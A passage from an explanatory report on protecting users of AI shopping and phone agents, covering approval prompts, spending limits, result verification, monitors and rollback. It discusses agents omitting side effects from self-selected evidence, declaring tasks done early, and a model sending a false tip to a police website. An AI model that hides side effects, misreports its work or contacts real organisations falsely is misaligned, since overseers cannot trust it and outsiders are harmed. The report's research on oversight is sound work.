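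| Rule for asking | Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs | Prompts per harmless run | Harmful actions held for approval, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Ask about writing but not reading | 1,895 | 1.57 | 18 |
| Session-aware gate | 1,904 | 1.57 | 29 |
| Session-aware gate, with web reading treated as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 1.56 | 18 |

The session-aware gate takes account of what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read data, the gate requires approval for any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. Opening a web page can be such a call, because the address the agent requests may contain private information, but a simple read/write rule treats it as harmless.

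All 11 extra actions depend on this one modeling choice, as the last row shows. The comparison therefore supports watching web requests after an agent has read private data, but it doesn't show that session-aware gates are better in general. The runs also came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which acted through software tools rather than taps on a screen.

Every rule that caught more than nine of the actions would also have produced many prompts. The session-aware gate would have prompted for approval on 22% of the calls in the harmless runs. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt.

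Nobody actually answered these prompts, so "held for approval" doesn't mean "prevented". A person might have approved all 29 harmful actions.

### How often people approve without reading

In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, approval fatigue means that people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many prompts. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything, but they may reject a plan simply because they want something different.

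An experiment provides stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and they might read more carefully if their own money were at stake. Still, the decline over the session is what we would expect from approval fatigue.

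The closest evidence for everyday tasks comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them.

Participants who had to approve every action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the others, so they were reading the requests at least to some extent. About a third approved a $12 travel insurance policy that nobody had requested, and about a third approved a $25 airport lounge pass. An agent that proposes enough small extras can evidently get users to buy some of them, though these approvals aren't all mistakes, since some participants may have decided that they wanted the insurance.

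Cutting the number of prompts did not make people more selective. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer had flagged, including all seven unrequested ones. They still approved the unrequested actions 46.1% of the time.

Too many prompts can also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent was running with automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

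In the replay, if users refused harmful actions as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, the session-aware gate would stop only about four of the 29. If they refused as often as Yan's participants refused unrequested actions, the simple read/write rule would stop about 11 of the 18 it covers. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different tasks. Still, a gate that asks at the right moments can protect people less than a weaker gate if they read only the weaker gate's prompts.

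*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. If a user has approved 20 cinema purchases in a row, the agent should not conclude that it may make the next one without asking.

### How far one approval extends

A person who approves one purchase has not necessarily approved the next. This was the issue in several consumer protection cases that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought in 2014 over children's purchases in mobile apps. According to the FTC, after a parent entered a password in Apple's app store to approve one purchase, the child could make more for 15 minutes without the password. Apple did not tell parents about this. In Google's store, the period was 30 minutes.

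Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and Google at least $19 million. Both also agreed to obtain customers' express, informed consent before charging them for purchases in apps. The FTC sued Amazon over similar charges, and a federal court found the company liable in 2016. One commissioner, Joshua Wright, dissented in the Apple case, arguing that the FTC had not properly weighed the harm to some parents against the convenience for other customers.

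The parents had consented to the first purchase, but nobody had told them how far their consent extended. AI agents can create the same confusion. Claude in Chrome, for example, lets a user choose "Allow all for this website". This option doesn't allow purchases, which Anthropic forbids, and Claude still asks before downloading files, granting authorizations or entering sensitive data. But if another agent offered the same option and could make purchases, a user who chose it to buy two tickets might unknowingly approve other purchases on the site.

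Consent that covers future purchases should therefore specify the recipient, the maximum price, the number of purchases and when it expires. An approval for "$38 to this cinema, once, within the next ten minutes" is much less likely to lead to an unexpected charge than "Allow payments".

### Limits, merchants and delays

Approval given in advance can replace some prompts if the possible loss is small. Waghmare and Sufi suggest an agent should ask before a compensable action (R2) or stay within a budget the user has already approved. They recommend asking each time before an action that is hard to recover from (R3). An agent should take an irreversible action (R4) only if the user explicitly authorizes it.

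A spending limit has to cover more than the price of a single purchase. With a limit of $40 per purchase and no other restriction, an agent could buy ten pairs of tickets at $38 and spend $380. If p is the limit per purchase, n the maximum number of purchases and T the limit on total spending, the most the agent can spend is

min(T, n × p)

Someone who goes to the cinema weekly could limit an agent to $40 per purchase and four purchases a month, with total spending capped at $120 a month. Signed payment mandates, covered in the section on getting money back, can record such limits in a form that others can verify.

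People may be reluctant to approve actions in advance. A third group in Yan's study beforehand set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but these participants approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

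Overall, the group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the group that approved every action. But "spend money" is a broad category, and Yan didn't test rules with amounts. People might find it easier to commit to a rule like "up to $40 at this cinema" than to allow or forbid all spending.

A list of allowed merchants reduces a different risk, that the agent pays the wrong seller. OpenAI recommends that developers limit an agent to listed sites and actions, and Anthropic lets companies restrict Claude to approved sites. If the list contains only the cinema's own site, the agent can't pay a fraudulent copy of it or an expensive reseller, but it can still buy tickets for the wrong night. The list also gives little protection on a marketplace where one site hosts thousands of sellers, unless the harness can check the seller's name.

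Delayed sending suits messages better than purchases. The harness could show the user a finished message and send it after ten minutes unless they cancel. The user then doesn't have to approve a correct message, and can stop a wrong one if they notice it in time. However, the harness treats silence as consent, so a user who has put the phone away gets no protection. Delaying the tap on "Pay" would be riskier, because the cinema may release the seats before the ten minutes are up.

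## Checking the result afterwards

After the agent has tapped "Pay" for the tickets, a check can no longer prevent the purchase, but it can limit the damage. If the payment failed, the user needs to know before the showing sells out. If it succeeded, the agent must not pay again. If the tickets are for the wrong night, someone has to notice before the refund deadline. These checks depend on what counts as evidence that the agent did the task.

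### Four kinds of evidence

The table lists the main kinds of evidence from the weakest to the strongest.

| Evidence | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | "I bought two tickets for 7 pm" | The agent may describe what it intended, or repeat its own misreading |
| The screen after the action | "Booking confirmed" | The screen may be out of date, leave out details, or look the same after a right and a wrong choice |
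| A fresh look by a separate verifier | A second model opens the order history | The verifier may make the same mistakes as the agent, and it sees only what the app displays |
| The third party's record | The cinema's booking entry, the bank's record of the charge | The record may be late or incomplete, and the user may have no access to it |

The ranking reflects how independent each kind of evidence is of the agent and how close it is to the action's effect, but it is only a rule of thumb. A bank statement proves that $38 left the account but not which showing the tickets are for, so the confirmation screen is better evidence of the date.

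The agent's report comes last because the agent may have an incentive to leave out its failures. Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *SmartSnap* that this incentive arises when developers reward an agent whenever a verifier believes it succeeded.

Evidence is useful to the extent that it is more likely to appear after a success than after a failure. Statisticians call this comparison a likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds that the task succeeded:

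odds after seeing E = odds before × P(E | success) / P(E | failure)

One look at the order history can be stronger evidence that an agent bought the right tickets than a detailed summary from the agent. As an invented example, suppose the agent buys the right tickets nine times out of ten, so the odds of success start at 9 to 1. If it reports success after 99% of its successes and 60% of its failures, a report of success multiplies the odds by only 1.65, which raises the probability of success from 90% to about 94%. If a search of the order history finds a matching booking after 98% of successes and 2% of failures, finding one multiplies the odds by 49, which raises the probability from 90% to 99.8%.

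Multiplying the likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence is valid only if their errors are independent. A second copy of the agent's model checking the same screen adds very little evidence, because it is likely to make the same mistakes.

### When right and wrong look the same

Sometimes the final screen doesn't show whether the agent did the task correctly. *ProBench*, a test of phone agents that Yang, Wang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, gives the example of the instruction "Buy the cheapest wireless mouse". One agent searches, sorts the results by price and picks the first. Another skips the sorting and picks a mouse at random. Both end on a purchase page that displays a wireless mouse, so an evaluator who sees only that page will pass both.

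In 149 of ProBench's tasks, such as looking up an account balance, the last screen shows everything an evaluator needs. In the other 68, the evaluator also needs to know what the agent did to get there. Either a program finds each tapped element in the accessibility tree and records its label, or a model compares the screens before and after each tap and describes the change. A second model then receives the list of actions and the final screenshot.

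Human reviewers agreed with 96.0% of the evaluator's verdicts on the first type of task. On the second type, they agreed with 89.7% when the evaluator used the labels and 94.1% when it used the model's descriptions, so even with a record of the steps, the evaluator was wrong on roughly one task in 10 to 17. The second type was also harder for the agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models tested, completed 45.6% of the first type and 27.9% of the second. Newer models would probably do better on both.

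A record that the agent tapped "Sort by price" suggests, but doesn't prove, that it chose the cheapest item. An agent could sort the list and then tap the second result, or compare every price without sorting. The sorted list is better evidence because it shows the chosen price next to the others. If a user asks for the cheapest 7 pm showing in town, the receipt will contain only one price. The harness has to save the other prices during the search because the user may be unable to recover them later.

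### Comparing the screen with a prediction

An agent can also check each step as it goes. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, present VeriGUI, an agent that predicts the effect of every action and then looks for that effect on the next screen. At each step, it does four things:

1. It reasons about the current screen and the task so far.
2. It judges whether the previous action had the predicted effect.
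3. It chooses the next action.
4. It predicts how that action will change the screen.

For example, the agent might tap "7 pm" and predict that a seat map will open. If the list of showings is still on the screen, the agent records a failure, looks for the cause (perhaps it tapped just beside the button) and tries something else. An agent without this check may tap the same spot repeatedly.

Recordings of screen tasks contain few failures to learn from, so the researchers created artificial ones. They paired a screen from before an action with a history that listed the action as already done. The correct response was to notice that nothing had changed and try again. Training on successful examples alone lowered a small model's rate of correct recoveries from 35.0% to 29.7%. When 30% of the examples were artificial failures, the rate rose to 45.5%, and further training by trial and reward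 raised it to 51.1%.

The larger version of VeriGUI recovered correctly in 52.5% of the test cases and repeated the failed action in 15.6%. GPT-5.1 recovered correctly in 21.9% and repeated the failed action in 11.0%, so it usually chose a different wrong action. In AndroidWorld, a test with working apps on a simulated phone, the larger VeriGUI completed 25.1% of tasks, compared with 14.9% for the model it was built from. Each step took 2.4 seconds instead of 1.3.

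### A second tap on "Pay"

VeriGUI's training and its recovery test both assume that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged. Zhang and colleagues cite some support for this, a study of 1,265 task runs in which 72.3% of the failures were timeouts caused by repeated, ineffective actions. They acknowledge that the assumption leaves out crashes, half-finished page changes and taps that open the wrong page.

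A payment screen can freeze after the payment has gone through, so an unchanged screen doesn't prove that the payment failed. VeriGUI has only two verdicts, "success" and "no change", and it gives the second whenever the screen doesn't match its prediction. It would therefore treat a frozen payment page as a failed tap. The usual correction is to tap again, which could repeat the payment.

Suppose that out of 1,000 taps on "Pay", 10 don't register and another 20 charge the card but leave the screen frozen for several seconds. An agent that always tapped again when it saw no change would complete the 10 missed purchases but, if the app accepted the second tap, pay twice for the 20 others.

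VeriGUI's reward scheme makes this mistake more likely. During training, the model earns 1 point for a correct verdict, loses 2 for reporting success after a failure, and loses 0.5 for reporting failure after a success. If p is the probability that the last action worked, the expected scores are

- for reporting success: p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2
- for reporting failure: (1 − p) − 0.5p = 1 − 1.5p

Reporting success scores higher only if p, the model's probability that the action worked, is greater than 2/3, so a model that is 60% sure a payment went through does better by reporting failure. This caution is sensible for most taps, because repeating one that worked does little harm. For "Pay", the penalties should be swapped so that wrongly reporting failure has the larger one, because repeating a successful payment could charge the user twice.

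The agent also needs a third verdict, "unknown", for commit points. After an unknown result, it should look for the booking in the order history or wait for the receipt, and ask the user if neither shows whether the booking went through. It should not tap again just because the screen looks the same.

### Letting the agent gather the proof

After making a purchase, an agent can check the order history just to get evidence that the purchase was completed. SmartSnap trains agents to take such steps, so that they have to complete the task and prove that they did.

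Cai and colleagues define a piece of evidence as an action paired with the app's immediate response. A final screenshot may not be enough, because the agent may have returned to the home page by the time it stops, and some tasks can only be verified by seeing what changed. When the agent finishes, it selects the most important pairs from its history by number. The harness then copies those pairs from the log, so the agent can't alter them.

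The agent follows three principles. Its evidence should be complete enough to prove success. It should also be concise enough for a verifier to read carefully. If the history contains no good evidence, the agent should find a creative way to get some. In one example, an agent installs a browser extension. The confirmation dialog disappears after the last click, but this doesn't prove that the extension is installed, so the agent checks the toolbar for its icon.

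A separate language model judges the evidence three times, and the task counts as complete if at least two verdicts are positive. The verifier must treat anything the evidence doesn't show as not having happened.

The tests covered 138 tasks in nine Android apps. The success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 10.1% to 36.2%, while conventional training on the same practice tasks raised it to 19.6%. Some of the difference may come from better demonstrations, since the two training sets contained answers from different models. After training, agents submitted an average of about 1.5 pieces of evidence per task. The results show that learning to prove success can make an agent more successful, but not how often the verifier was right or whether a selection of evidence leads to better verdicts than the full log.

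#### The objection to self-certification

Even if every piece of evidence is genuine, the agent still decides which pieces the verifier sees. An agent that bought the right tickets but also signed the user up for marketing emails could submit only the booking confirmation. The verifier would then see proof of the purchase but no evidence of the signup.

Under SmartSnap's rule against assumptions, the verifier treats anything missing from the evidence as not having happened. This keeps it from accepting unproven successes but makes side effects harder to detect, because it also ignores an unreported tap on "Agree". Training penalizes the agent for submitting too much evidence, which gives it another reason to leave such a tap out.

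An honest agent can cause a similar problem by misunderstanding the request. If it wrongly thinks the user wants tomorrow's showing, it will collect good evidence that it booked that showing. A verifier can catch this only if it has a source other than the agent for what the user wanted.

Evidence gathered by the agent can still be useful, because the agent is already inside the app and can often find the decisive screen faster than anyone else. It would be safer to let the agent suggest where to look, and have someone else decide what has to be proved and check for changes the agent didn't mention.

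### Stating the result in advance

An end-state contract specifies what has to be proved. It states what must be true when the task ends and what must remain unchanged. TaskVM, the system that Yang and colleagues present in *Task-State Governance*, builds its whole interface around such a contract. It keeps track of three things:

- The desired state, D, contains the values the agent is supposed to bring about.
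- The preserved state, P, contains the facts the agent must leave alone.
- The observed state, O, contains what the apps currently display.

The task is valid only if the observed state satisfies both of the others:

Valid ⟺ (O ⊨ D) ∧ (O ⊨ P)

Here ⊨ means "satisfies" and ∧ means "and". An agent that achieves everything the user asked for but changes a protected fact has failed. For the cinema purchase, the contract and the result of a check might look like this:

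| | Required at the end | Observed afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired | One new booking for *M*, today at 7 pm, two adults | One new booking, today, 7 pm, two adults | Met |
| Desired | One charge of at most $40 | $38 in the order history | Met, as far as the app shows |
| Preserved | Default card unchanged | Same card | Met |
| Preserved | Marketing emails off | On | Violated |
| Preserved | Next week's booking unchanged | Unchanged | Met |

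Checking the fourth row of the contract reveals side effects that a list of steps can leave out, which is the weakness of plan review described earlier. The contract also remains valid if the agent takes a different route, for example because a pop-up forces it to go back, whereas a plan would need revising.

But somebody still has to decide what to protect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this takes effort but argue that it is easier than piecing together what happened from a long log. A user who has never thought about marketing emails won't list them. The user could simply write "change nothing else", but to check that, a verifier would have to compare every settings page before and after the task. For common apps, a developer or the agent's provider could supply a standard list of settings to protect, and the user could add to it.

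A contract also can't undo a violation, but its desired part can serve as a pre-action check as well.

#### The independent verifier

When an agent in TaskVM claims to have finished a task, a separate verifier compares new screenshots with the contract before the task closes. The verifier has its own prompt and can't see the agent's reasoning, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't influence it.

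The verifier also requires evidence that the change took place during the task. Suppose the user already had two tickets for tonight and wanted two more for friends. An agent that did nothing could point to the existing booking and claim success. The agent would pass only with evidence that a second booking had appeared.

TaskVM's verifier is only partly independent of its agent, because the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played both roles in the experiments. Yang and colleagues concede that separating the roles doesn't rule out shared errors. TaskVM also hides from its models any information a person couldn't see on the screen, including the labels in the accessibility tree. This lets its checks work in any app, but the verifier can't use those labels to check whether a faint box is ticked.

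The verifier can't check what the screen doesn't show either. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a travel booking page shows a new date, but that doesn't prove that the airline's systems have processed a refund or cancellation. The verifier can also miss notifications that appear and disappear between two screenshots.

### How well TaskVM worked

Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two simpler agents on 36 tasks in simulated apps. One acted directly on each screenshot, and the other wrote a plan first. All three used the same model. An evaluation program with access to the apps' true state checked whether each run met all the conditions that applied to it, such as reaching the required values, leaving protected fields alone and stopping when told to.

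| | TaskVM | Direct control | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed, out of 36 | 21 | 18 | 17 |
| Average share of conditions met | 87.0% | 76.1% | 73.7% |
| Trials in which the agent restored the earlier state | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Model calls | 1,126 | 1,361 | 1,031 |
| Total running time | 19,960 s | 9,010 s | 6,695 s |

The simpler agents made errors that a contract is meant to catch. The direct agent often declared a task finished before a web page had saved the change, and the planning agent sometimes altered neighboring fields when it revised its plan.

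The advantage is small, though. TaskVM passed three more tasks than the direct agent, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 15 percentage points worse to 31 points better. In a second comparison, where the agents also had written instructions for common procedures, TaskVM alone succeeded in five of 35 pairs of runs and the direct agent alone in three. TaskVM also failed 15 of the 36 tasks in the main test, so checking the result did not ensure that the agent could achieve it.

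TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as direct control, or roughly nine minutes per task instead of four. Yang and colleagues point out that verification accounts for only part of the extra time, because TaskVM also translates screens into editable fields and updates its interface. Someone buying cinema tickets could avoid most of the delay by checking the contract only once before and once after pressing "Pay".

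TaskVM restored an earlier state in four of six trials, while the two simpler agents never did, largely because they had no restore command. Six trials are too few to establish how reliable TaskVM's own command is. In a separate set of 18 harder cases, where goals changed or conflicted during the task, TaskVM passed 17. The one failure came in a case that required it to undo earlier work.

#### What users gained

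In one study, 37 people each supervised tasks with both TaskVM and a chat interface. Both interfaces replayed recorded runs so that the agent behaved identically. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.54 with TaskVM and 4.36 with chat. People's sense of being able to stop and correct the agent averaged 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat. Eleven people used TaskVM's rollback function, and two tried to roll something back through chat.

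With each interface, 18 of the 35 scored interventions had achieved the intended result by the end of the task. Yang and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the replayed runs gave people equal opportunities, not as evidence that the two interfaces would work equally well with a live agent.

The individual results are odd. Eighteen people succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with chat, one with neither and nobody with both. If success with the two interfaces had been independent, about nine people would have succeeded with both. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the way individuals intervened, but this doesn't explain why nobody succeeded with both. The assignment of tasks or the scoring may have contributed, so the equal totals are weak evidence about whether either interface is better.

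People may have understood the situation better with TaskVM. They answered 84.8% of questions about the state of the apps correctly, compared with 73.3% with chat, but only eight people answered such questions under both conditions. The study shows that people trust an agent more when they can see a contract and a rollback button, but not that this extra trust is justified.

In a follow-up, 14 of the participants gave a live agent tasks of their own. Some searched for videos that the simulated app didn't contain. TaskVM reported that it couldn't find them instead of substituting something similar. This annoyed people but was the correct result.

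### People who review the agent's log

If no automatic verifier is available, the user can read the log of what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined how well this works in three Microsoft studies from February 2026, each with 12 participants. All participants worked at a large technology company, so they were probably more familiar with such agents than most users.

In the first study, people used the browser agent Magentic-UI and reviewed its ordinary log. The pizza order described earlier, in which a participant believed the log over the cart, was the only wrong result in nine attempts at that task. Participants ended up with more wrong answers in a harder task about the price of aquarium tickets. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

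People also disagreed about what counted as done. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes but still accepted the list as good enough. A strict verifier would have rejected the list, which is a reason to let the user decide how much a violation matters.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. The table shows how often participants judged the agent's answers correctly.

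| Summary | When the answer was wrong | All answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 57% |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 63% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this kind of judgment because it shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing whether each one worked. The list of requirements draws attention to the result instead, much as an end-state contract does. However, each format was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The list also took the longest to use, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others.

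For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the log and compared this new interface with the original. People who correctly identified an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the original. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the original, a difference too small to be meaningful in a study of this size. Judging by the published averages, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface.

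When people accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old. The size of this effect is very uncertain because the study had only 12 participants, but an increase in confidence without an increase in accuracy is a concern in a tool for finding errors.

The likely cause is the source of the checklist's green ticks, which the researchers took from the agent's log. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a tick. The new interface therefore presented the agent's report in a more convincing form. A checklist for the cinema purchase should take its ticks from the order history or the receipt.

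### Finding the decisions worth checking

Another way to help reviewers is to direct them to the few steps that matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether a second model, called a monitor, can find an agent's consequential decisions and the evidence for them. Their tests come from software engineering and cover three situations:

- The instructions leave out an important condition, and the monitor has to find where the code settles the matter anyway.
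- The code departs from the instructions, although all the existing tests still pass. For example, a program that should count only exact matches also accepts answers with a similar meaning.
- An agent makes a choice that the user later objects to, and the monitor has to find it without seeing the objection. In one case, the agent's cleanup routine risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

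In the second situation, as in the purchase of the cheapest mouse, the usual check gives the same result whether the work is right or wrong.

Sun and colleagues also developed a program to organize the evidence. It groups the entries in a long record by activity, links related activities and keeps a reference to each original entry. It uses fixed rules, so it doesn't add a model's interpretation at this stage. In tests with eight models, monitors identified decisions and located evidence better in most comparisons when they received the organized record instead of the original material.

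A similar monitor for a phone agent might pick three moments out of 20 taps and show the user the screenshot for each: the choice of the Market Street branch, the tap on "Agree" and the payment. The user could review these faster than the full log, and they would be harder for the agent to manipulate than evidence it selected itself. But coding agents leave files and command outputs that a monitor can search, while a phone agent's log may contain only screenshots. If the harness took no screenshot when the agent tapped "Agree", the monitor can't find evidence of that tap.

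### When the evidence is in someone else's system

Sometimes the record needed to check an agent's action belongs to an organization that doesn't know it should look. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes such a case, which Anthropic disclosed in a report in October. On July 18, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, where the model filled in the tip form and indicated that it might have information about a case.

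Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the submission, and the police had been unaware of the tip until then. They found it in the website's records and confirmed that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them.

Most of the checks in this section would not have flagged this action. The model meant to submit a form, so a check like VeriGUI's would have found the expected confirmation and recorded a success. A SmartSnap agent could have submitted that confirmation as proof. An end-state contract would have helped only if it had included a condition such as "send nothing to real organizations". The action was wrong because the tip was false and went to a real police department, and checking only whether the form went through can't detect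 either problem.

The two organizations also held different parts of the evidence. Anthropic could establish what its model had sent, but it needed the website's records to find out whether a detective had acted on it. The police could search those records but had no reason to suspect that one tip among the spam came from an AI company's experiment, so Anthropic had to start the investigation by telling them.

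A spam filter, rather than a check by the model or its developer, kept the tip from reaching detectives. If the filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent weeks on it before anyone told them it was false. Operators should therefore review agents' submissions to outsiders within hours and contact the recipient as soon as they find a mistake. The user who bought cinema tickets is in a better position because the cinema sends a receipt automatically.

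## Undoing an agent's changes in apps and on devices

When a check finds that the agent switched on marketing emails or replaced the default card in the cinema's app, the agent can often change the setting back. Correcting a booking for the wrong night also requires the cinema's cooperation, and the next section covers refunds. Even within the user's own apps and devices, "rollback" can mean several things, some of which leave the mistake in place.

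### Three operations called rollback

*PrecogUI* (Kang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a phone agent that tries to recover when a tap leads to an unexpected screen. The paper distinguishes three operations that people often call rollback. The last column of the table applies each one to a purchase of the wrong tickets.

| Operation | What it restores | After the wrong purchase |
|---|---|---|
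| Navigation recovery: the agent presses Back, Close or Home and checks where it has arrived | The agent's place in the app | The seat map is on the screen again, and the order stands |
| Episode restart: a test program starts the task again | The known starting state of a test task | On a real phone, the agent starts again with the order already placed |
| Checkpoint restoration: an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, loads a saved state | The apps, files and settings on the imitation phone | The phone may show no trace of the order, but the cinema's server still has it |

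None of these operations can recall a payment or a message, because they change only the device or the test environment, and the payment is recorded on somebody else's computer. Restoring a checkpoint could make a mistake harder to find, since it may erase the phone's record of the purchase.

Before each action, PrecogUI stores the last confirmed screenshot, the screenshot's layout and the chosen action. Kang and colleagues point out that this record helps the agent diagnose an error, but the agent can't use it to return to an earlier state. A user scrolling through a history of such screenshots could easily mistake them for restore points.

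In tests on three collections of long tasks, the agent needed recovery in 12.4% to 18.6% of runs and recovered in about 70% of those. The tests excluded purchases and messages, so the figures measure how often an agent can recover from getting lost in an app, not how often it can undo the effects of its actions.

### Going back through screens

Even returning to an earlier screen can be difficult. *MobileExplorer* (2026) describes an agent that explores an app while its model is still choosing the next action, and then has to return to where it started. Android's Back button may close a dialog, hide the keyboard or skip several screens. After each press, the agent therefore compares the current screen with the starting one. It computes a short string of bits, H, from each image in such a way that similar images get similar strings, and accepts the screen if

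d(H(current), H(start)) ≤ τ

where d is the number of bits that differ and τ is a small tolerance. If no screen matches, the agent goes to the phone's home screen and repeats the recorded actions that led to the starting point.

This works for navigation but is risky once an action has had an effect. A tolerance that ignores a new advertisement may also ignore a newly ticked box. Repeating the recorded actions would repeat any purchase among them. If the agent tapped "Agree" on a notice that appears only once, repeating the tap would hit something else.

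An agent may also have to go back more than one step. If it picks the wrong branch of the cinema, the next few screens may look normal, and the mistake may come to light only when there is no 7 pm showing. Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *BEAP-Agent*, found that when an agent noticed an error, the cause was often not the step it had just taken. Their agent treats a task as a tree in which every screen is a branching point and every action leads along a branch. For a screen s, they define

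U(s) = the actions available in s that the agent has not yet tried

The agent uses depth-first search. It follows one branch until nothing is left to try, then returns to the nearest earlier screen that still has untried actions, where U(s) is not empty. The planner divides the task into smaller ones, the executor clicks and types, and the tracker updates the plan and decides when to go back. To go back, the executor works out a route from the history, and the tracker checks that the agent has arrived. The planner then writes a new plan that avoids the failed path.

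With backtracking, BEAP-Agent completed 28.2% of the 369 desktop tasks in OSWorld, compared with 26.3% without it. The difference is about seven tasks and could be due to chance. The agent tried to backtrack in 35.8% of tasks and succeeded in 65.5% of its attempts, which took 2.72 steps on average. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o and a small open model, so a current agent would complete many more tasks, but it might also make fewer mistakes and gain less from backtracking.

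Depth-first search also assumes that going back to a screen restores the choices the agent had there. This fails after a purchase, because the two seats are taken and the money is spent. An agent can safely explore the film list and the seat map this way, but a harness should not let it go back past a commit point and continue as if the committed action had been undone.

### Preparing to undo before acting

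Some actions can't be reversed because they destroy the information needed to undo them. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a set of tasks in real Chinese phone apps, resets the apps after each test by having an agent carry out the steps in reverse. This works if the task was to turn on a message filter. But once an agent has marked every message in the video app Bilibili as read, it can no longer tell which ones were unread unless someone listed them beforehand.

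In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn this into a rule for building tools. Every tool that changes something has three stages. The table compares their example of deleting a database with a phone equivalent.

| Stage | Deleting a database | Changing the default card |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Save the database's structure and rows | Record which card is the default |
| Execute | Delete the database | Select the other card |
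| Reverse | Rebuild the database from the saved copy | Select the recorded card again |

CoAgent needs these reverses because it lets several agents work on the same files or servers at once. It ranks the agents before they start, and the result should be the same as if they had worked one after another in that order. If a higher-ranked agent makes a change late, CoAgent may have to reverse what lower-ranked agents have done, apply the late change and let those agents redo their work.

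CoAgent can't undo a payment or an email to an outsider, so it marks such tools as unrecoverable and refuses to run them until every agent ahead in the order has finished. Suppose one agent is choosing the date of a family outing and another is buying the cinema tickets. The second agent has to wait, because if it paid and the first agent then moved the outing to Saturday, no stored script could reverse the payment. This is Gray's rule of leaving real actions until last, extended to a group of agents. Waiting protects against a change by another agent, but a payment that was wrong from the start would still go through when its turn came.

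In a test on 71 server-administration tasks, all 12 tools that changed something had a working reverse. Results would probably be worse for phone apps, because many server commands have an obvious opposite, such as scaling a service up and down. CoAgent also works on commands rather than taps, and it deletes the saved information as soon as an agent's work becomes final. A phone agent should keep that information longer, since the user may not notice a changed setting until the next day.

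An agent's related changes also have to be undone together. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a report about it on the user's computer. If the user restores only the computer, the report disappears but the corrections remain. Planarian takes a snapshot of local files and running programs and records a compensating action for each remote change, so it can reverse both. It then tells the agent what the current state is, because the agent's history would otherwise describe effects that no longer exist. In tests on system and database administration, Planarian added only 1% to 3% to the running time. But it can reverse remote changes only if they go through service calls it supports, so it can't undo changes made by tapping in a cinema's app.

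*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. TaskVM, the system built around an end-state contract, has a rollback dialog that, according to Yang and colleagues, shows the user which steps it can restore and marks the effects it can't automatically offset.

### Removing the mistake and keeping later work

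A saved copy can itself do damage if somebody has worked on the file since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four versions of a text file that an agent had edited. In some trials nobody touched the file afterwards. In others, a second person edited a different paragraph or the same line. The researchers then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit:

- Restoring the whole file from the saved copy erased the second person's work in all eight cases with a later edit.
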